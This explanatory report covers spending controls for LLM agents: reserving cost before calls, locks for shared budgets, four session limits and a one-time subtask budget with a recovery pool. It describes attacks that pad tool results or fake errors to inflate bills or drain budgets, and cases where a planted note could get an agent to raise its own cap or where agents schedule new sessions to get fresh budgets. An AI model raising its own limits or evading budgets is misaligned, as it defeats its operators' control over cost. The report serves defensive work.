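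A rate limit gives people time to react. If the developer checks the account every morning, the loss can't exceed one day's allowance. But the limit won't end a loop by itself. When a customer exceeds it, Anthropic returns an error with the required wait time, and a runtime that waits and retries will continue the loop at the permitted speed.

### Reserving the cost before the call

A budget limits total spending if the runtime checks it at the right time. The simplest method is to add up the cost after each call and stop once the total exceeds the budget. With a $1.00 budget, an agent that has spent $0.95 can still make a $0.20 call, which brings the total to $1.15.

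To prevent this, the runtime has to set aside the most that a call could cost before sending it:

reservation = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

Before each call, the runtime reserves the most the call could cost. It can count the input tokens because it assembled the text, and it can set a maximum length for the answer. For 10,000 input tokens at $3 per million and a maximum of 4,000 output tokens at $15 per million, it reserves $0.09. If less than that is left in the budget, it doesn't send the call. If the model writes only 200 tokens, the call costs $0.033 and the runtime returns the other $0.057 to the budget.

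*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do and use, distinguishes reserving budget from checking it. A check confirms that the remaining budget covers an operation, but another operation can use the same budget a moment later. A reservation prevents this by setting the amount aside. The design also covers calls whose outcome is unclear, for example because the connection failed after the runtime sent the request. Unless it has a better measurement, the runtime deducts the full reservation from the budget. This can overcount a legitimate task's usage, but it stops attackers from making uncounted calls by breaking connections at the right moment.

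*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compared a reserve-first budget with five existing arrangements. Khan ran each one 30 times on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a spending cap of $0.02. All five existing arrangements exceeded the cap every time, while the reserve-first budget never did. Two of the five tracked spending but checked it only after each call. The other three, in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns, which doesn't limit the price of each one. Turn limits aren't designed to enforce a dollar amount, but Khan found developers relying on them for that purpose.

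Khan's budget is a Rust library. On single-agent tasks, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates enforced the cap equally well. The order of operations therefore matters more than the tool, and most developers could add a reservation to their existing agent.

Reservations also tie up money that calls don't use. Khan's default estimates set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5, and the runtime returns the difference only after the call finishes. If the whole budget is smaller than the worst-case cost of a single call, the runtime rejects every call. A developer who sets the budget from last month's average bill may therefore block ordinary work. The estimates become almost exact if the runtime first has the provider count the tokens, but in Khan's tests this added roughly one to two seconds per call.

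### Agents that share a budget

Checking the budget and spending from it in separate steps causes a worse problem when several agents run at once. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents shared a cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked that enough money was left, called the model, and then recorded the cost of 23 units. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

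A lock fixes this by letting only one agent at a time check the budget and make a reservation. With the lock, the cap held in all 30 runs. But only one of the three agents could call the model, because each reservation was for 31 units and a second one didn't fit under the cap. Two calls would actually have used 46 units, so the locked version rejected a call that would have fit within the budget.

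Khan also tried dividing the budget equally among the three agents in advance. With a budget of 60 units, each agent's share was too small to cover its reservation, so none ran. With 100 units, all three finished, using 69 units in total, as before. In Khan's Rust library, a program that lets two agents spend the same share doesn't compile, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a programmer remembering to use the lock.

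The result of 30 out of 30 is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Khan wrote the faulty program for the test and set the model to give nearly identical answers each time, so the 30 runs were effectively one demonstration repeated. The flaw would also have been harmless with a cap of 69 units or more. But the excess can grow with the number of agents. If the invoicing company ran fifty agents on a shared budget, all fifty could pass the check before the first one recorded its cost.

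### Four limits on a session

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks padded tool results to raise the bill, also designed a defence. The runtime applies four limits before it sends old tool results back to the model. They tested a strict, a moderate and a relaxed version. These are the moderate settings:

| Limit | What it restricts | Moderate setting |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Context size | 20,000 input tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
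| D2 | Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first input if the growth also exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| D3 | Repeated calls | 5 tool turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| D4 | Spending | $0.10 per session |

The 20-call session shows how they interact. It starts with 2,000 tokens of context, and each tool result adds 1,000. At $3 per million tokens, without caching and leaving out the model's answers, the totals grow like this:

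| Call | Input for this call | Input so far | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,000 | 20,000 | $0.060 |
| 6 | 7,000 | 27,000 | $0.081 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 35,000 | $0.105 |
| 8 | 9,000 | 44,000 | $0.132 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 54,000 | $0.162 |

The growth limit (D2) never triggers, because 1,000 tokens per call is far below both of its thresholds. The limit on repeated calls (D3) allows five tool turns in a row and stops the session at the sixth. Without it, the session would cross the spending limit (D4) at the seventh call. If that failed too, the session would exceed its total allowance of input tokens (D1) at the ninth. The full session would have cost $0.69, so the limits prevent most of the expense. They would also stop a legitimate session of this size at the same point, and the developer would still have a wrong invoice date.

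Zhang and colleagues applied the limits to recordings of 41 multi-turn attacks. All three versions of the limits stopped every attack before its recorded end, but the attacker couldn't respond to the defence because these were recordings. The growth limit accounted for most of the effect. In one recording, the moderate version stopped the attack after it had cost $0.022, but without the growth limit the cost reached $0.151.

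An attacker who knows the thresholds can pad more slowly, so the researchers also constructed seven sessions to test each limit. In one, the context grew by 9,999 tokens a turn, just under the threshold, but it exceeded the limit on context size at the third turn, after spending $0.103. With all four limits on, none of the seven sessions cost more than $0.105. This supports combining the limits, since an attack that avoids one tends to run into another. However, seven sessions written by the defenders can't represent everything an attacker might try.

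The spending limit only stops later calls and doesn't reserve money for the current one, so spending can exceed the limit. One recorded attack, which sent the agent from tool to tool, reached $0.128 before the moderate version stopped it. Reserving money for each call would prevent this, but it would also block some calls that would have stayed within the limit.

In live tests, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next call to the model. The other two had already failed because the provider rejected the oversized request.

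### What the limits do to honest work

Zhang and colleagues report two false alarms in 1,050 honest runs, or 0.19%, for the growth limit alone. Those runs averaged about three turns each, so they are weak evidence about long tasks. When the researchers tried 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps, the moderate limit on repeated calls interrupted every one at the sixth turn. A developer who switched on all four limits would therefore see more false alarms than the 0.19% figure suggests.

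The researchers then changed that limit so that a long series of calls counts against the agent only if the context is also growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the spending limit still interrupted seven. Together, the four limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the change, so the results don't show how well it works on new tasks.

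A spending limit can grow as the agent makes progress. In one experiment, the agent started with a budget of $0.10, which rose to $0.13 after it reached seven of the task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The runtime verified each milestone itself, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit by claiming progress. On 24 new workflows, with the other three limits off, the agent completed 22 with this budget and 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10. The fixed cap cut off nine workflows, and the growing budget cut off none.

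The comparison doesn't separate the effect of progress checks from the effect of extra money. Sessions with the growing budget cost $0.113 on average, more than the fixed cap allowed, and a fixed cap of $0.16 might have done just as well. The order of the runs also affected the outcome. Under the fixed cap, the agent completed 4 of the 12 workflows it ran first and 9 of the 12 it ran second, when caching could lower the price. In principle, progress checks should prevent an attack that achieves nothing from ever getting more than the first $0.10. That seems right, but this test included no attacks.

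Progress is also easier to verify in some jobs than in others. For the invoicing bug, the runtime could run the failing test itself and release more money if it passes. Because the agent can edit the tests, the runtime would have to use a copy that the agent can't access.

### One-time budgets and a recovery pool

*Bounded Autonomy*, the defence by Chen and colleagues, divides a task into subtasks before the agent starts and gives each subtask a single budget, based on the upper end of what similar legitimate work has used. The agent can't get a new budget by retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask. It can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks, and it can start the next one only after the runtime has checked the result of the previous one.

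All calls pass through a gateway, which keeps a ledger of tokens. Every token in the total allowance H is in exactly one of five places:

H = spent + reserved for calls in progress + held by subtasks + unassigned + recovery pool

Suppose H is 100,000 tokens and a subtask receives 30,000. Its first call has 8,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,000, so the gateway reserves 12,000. The call then uses 8,500.

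| | Before the call | During the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | 0 | 0 | 8,500 |
| Reserved | 0 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Held by the subtask | 30,000 | 18,000 | 21,500 |
| Unassigned | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Recovery pool | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each column adds up to 100,000. Since the gateway never sends a call without a reservation, and no call can use more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed H.

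The recovery pool is for subtasks that run out of tokens, get stuck or hit a temporary fault. In the experiments, it held 10% of the total budget and allowed at most three attempts for the whole task. It can't be refilled. With any budget, an attacker can keep asking for more tokens if the runtime grants them whenever a subtask runs out, but one padded result can end the task if the runtime never grants more. A limited pool addresses both risks.

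The researchers tested the defence on customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or fixing a phone line. They compared the defended agent with a baseline agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets, gateway or recovery pool. Without an attack, the two agents performed about equally. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both completed 76% of tasks, and the baseline used an average of 179,400 tokens while the defended agent used 179,800. The next table gives the results for the same model under the strongest version of each attack. "Extra" means tokens above that agent's own use without an attack.

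| Attack | Baseline | Defended | Extra, baseline | Extra, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 733,400 | about 31,000 |
| Padding added to the context four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 95,300 | 33,000 |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 38,900 | 27,400 |

The defence cut total use by 76.9% for the large result, 22.5% for the padding and only 5.1% for the errors. It was far more consistent than these percentages suggest, since the defended agent wasted around 30,000 tokens in all three cases. The percentages differ mainly because the attacks increased the baseline's token use by such different amounts. Four brief error messages added little to the baseline's use, so the defence had little to cut. The test didn't cover a tool that keeps reporting errors for hours, though the total allowance would still apply.

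Reducing resource use sometimes lowered task success. Under the heaviest padding, the defended agent completed 43% of tasks and the baseline 57%, but with the false errors, the defended agent completed 48% and the baseline 43%. There were only 127 test tasks, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance, but the 14-point drop under padding probably isn't. With the defense, a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also used fewer resources and, under the strongest attacks, completed fewer tasks.

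The guarantee holds against an attacker who can manipulate what tools return but can't tamper with the runtime, gateway or ledger. It requires that the agent can call a model only through the gateway, and that the provider enforces the maximum answer length and reports usage correctly. The runtime also needs a trustworthy record, such as the airline's own booking database, to check whether each subtask is done.

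A company that handles thousands of similar refund requests can meet these conditions. The invoicing developer would struggle to list the subtasks of an obscure bug in advance, but could still use the ledger and the recovery pool with one budget for the whole task.

### Tokens that the reservation misses

A reservation covers the worst case only if the provider can't charge for more than the runtime allowed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can break this condition. Khan points out that providers charge for reasoning that the customer never sees, and that the usual limit on output doesn't always apply to it. The hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If the invoicing agent reserves enough for an answer of 4,000 tokens and the model also produces 40,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the reservation covers less than a tenth of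 the output.

Some providers let customers cap reasoning or choose a lower level of effort. Khan recommends using those controls first, since the provider enforces them, and then adding the permitted reasoning to each reservation. This makes reservations much larger, so the runtime refuses calls sooner. Chen and colleagues' gateway has a partial safeguard. If the provider reports more usage than the gateway reserved, the gateway stops sending calls and ends the run, but the company already owes money for that usage.

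Budgets also depend on the provider's usage reports. When a user cancels an answer halfway through, the final report may never arrive, in which case the runtime undercounts. Khan simulated a provider that reported half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their caps. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the runtime's count with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 22.9%. *Agent libOS* also states that its counters don't represent actual charges. Developers should therefore periodically compare the runtime's totals with the provider's invoice, even if the budget seems to be working.

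### Accidental overspending

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of cases in which agents overspent without any attacker. He searched the public issue trackers of 21 projects and confirmed 63 incidents between 2023 and April 2026. In the most expensive, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user lost $235 in four days because Claude Code kept condensing its own history. In a third case, software that monitored an agent made a single model call of up to two million tokens.

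Another 47 entries in the catalogue describe missing or broken budget controls but no confirmed loss. Retry loops are the largest of Khan's eight groups, with 27 of the 110 entries. The grouping is rough, since a second reader who sorted the entries independently agreed with Khan only moderately. The two agreed much more on which entries were real incidents.

The count of 63 doesn't measure how common overspending is. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", chose projects partly because they had such reports, and included only public, English-language GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. Losses that companies kept private don't appear. The catalogue does show that unrelated teams make the same mistakes. Khan found no case in which developers fixed such a fault before it had cost at least one user money.

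An attacker can deliberately trigger faults that also happen by accident, so limits set for accidents also help against attacks. For example, a budget caps the bill whether an agent reads a tool result that an attacker has padded or a log file that is huge by accident. The risk of accidents also gives a company a reason to set limits even if it doubts that anyone will attack it.

### What is on by default

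Model providers apply some limits automatically. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organization in one of the three standard tiers (Start, Build and Scale) has rate limits and a monthly spending cap, and it can set a lower spending limit itself. Anthropic says the limits are meant to reduce unintentional overspending and share resources fairly. However, the default cap can be far more than the invoicing company wants to lose on one bug.

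Khan lists comparable spending limits for whole organizations at OpenAI, and budget rules on Amazon's model service that can cut off access when a customer crosses a threshold. These limits are stronger than any limit in the agent's runtime because the provider can enforce them even if the runtime is faulty. But they apply to an account or a similarly broad unit, and they can't set separate budgets for agents in the same session or add up spending across providers.

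Frameworks offer less. In 28 of Khan's entries, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or didn't work, and 14 more were requests to add one. Many frameworks do limit turns, but reaching the limit can end a task badly. When asked how an agent should wind down after reaching it, a maintainer of OpenAI's framework replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." These entries go back to 2023 and some of the gaps may have closed since, so developers should check a framework's current version before relying on it.

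Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public MCP servers and related connection software for signs of their four kinds of limit. Only 71 had any, and none had all four. Developers therefore can't count on the servers to help, but the scan isn't evidence about agents. The researchers argue that the agent's runtime has to enforce the limits, and a hostile server is unlikely to limit its own attack.

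By default, an agent's spending limit applies to the whole account and there is often no limit for a single task, so the developer has to add one.

### Limits that the agent can change

A budget is one of the settings that an agent must not be able to change. If an invoicing agent can edit the file that contains its spending cap, a stranger can write a note that gets it to raise the cap and then waste the money. The running total of spending needs the same protection, because resetting it to zero has the same effect as raising the cap.

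An agent can also exceed its budget without editing anything. If each session has its own cap and the agent can schedule new sessions, as the OpenClaw agents did when they created recurring jobs, every session starts with a full budget. The same happens if a runtime gives each helper agent a fresh budget or loses the running total when it restarts. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by tying the budget to the subtask and keeping a permanent record of what that subtask has received. In a simpler system, a daily cap on everything the agent starts would serve the same purpose.

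Zhang and colleagues propose a hierarchy for setting limits. The provider sets the maximum, the company divides it among its applications, developers define what counts as progress in a task, and users can set a lower limit for their own work. The tightest limit always applies, and nobody can raise a limit set by someone higher up. The agent can't set limits. It can report that it has run out of money, but a person or a rule it can't influence decides whether it gets more.

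A runtime limit also can't count calls that bypass the runtime. If an attacker steals the company's key, as one of the Claude Code flaws allowed, the attacker's calls never reach the invoicing agent's ledger, and only the provider's limits still apply.

### Hitting the cap on purpose

An attacker can stop the invoicing company from sending its bills at the end of the month just by using up the agent's budget beforehand, because the agent stops when the budget is spent. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* in October 2025, organizations that reached their monthly spending limit had to wait unless they qualified for a higher tier. Rate limits can also stop an agent, though for less time. Anthropic sets them for the whole organization, so one agent in a loop can use up the allowance and cause errors for the company's other agents.

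In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues tested their defence with and without the recovery pool, averaging over all strengths of each attack. The pool raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 21% to 58% under padding, from 23% to 64% with large tool results, and from 31% to 55% with false errors. A strict budget with no way to recover would have saved the company money but let the attacker stop most of the agent's work.

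Per-session spending caps make a shared budget harder to exhaust. If the invoicing company has $300 a month for all its agents and an attacker can waste $0.69 per session, the money is gone after 435 sessions. With a cap of $0.10 per session, the attacker needs 3,000. A stranger who plants a note in one repository would find it difficult to reach 3,000, because each session starts only when a developer gives the agent work. A visitor to a public chat agent can start sessions at will, so the company also needs a per-visitor limit that visitors can't get around by opening new accounts.

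The company can also separate its budgets, so that strangers who use up the public agent's allowance can't stop the agent that sends the invoices. It could hold back part of the monthly total for work due on a certain day, and set an alert well below the cap so that someone can investigate before anything stops. However, each share has to cover the worst-case cost of at least one call, and smaller shares run out sooner on legitimate but difficult tasks. Khan's three agents ran into this drawback.
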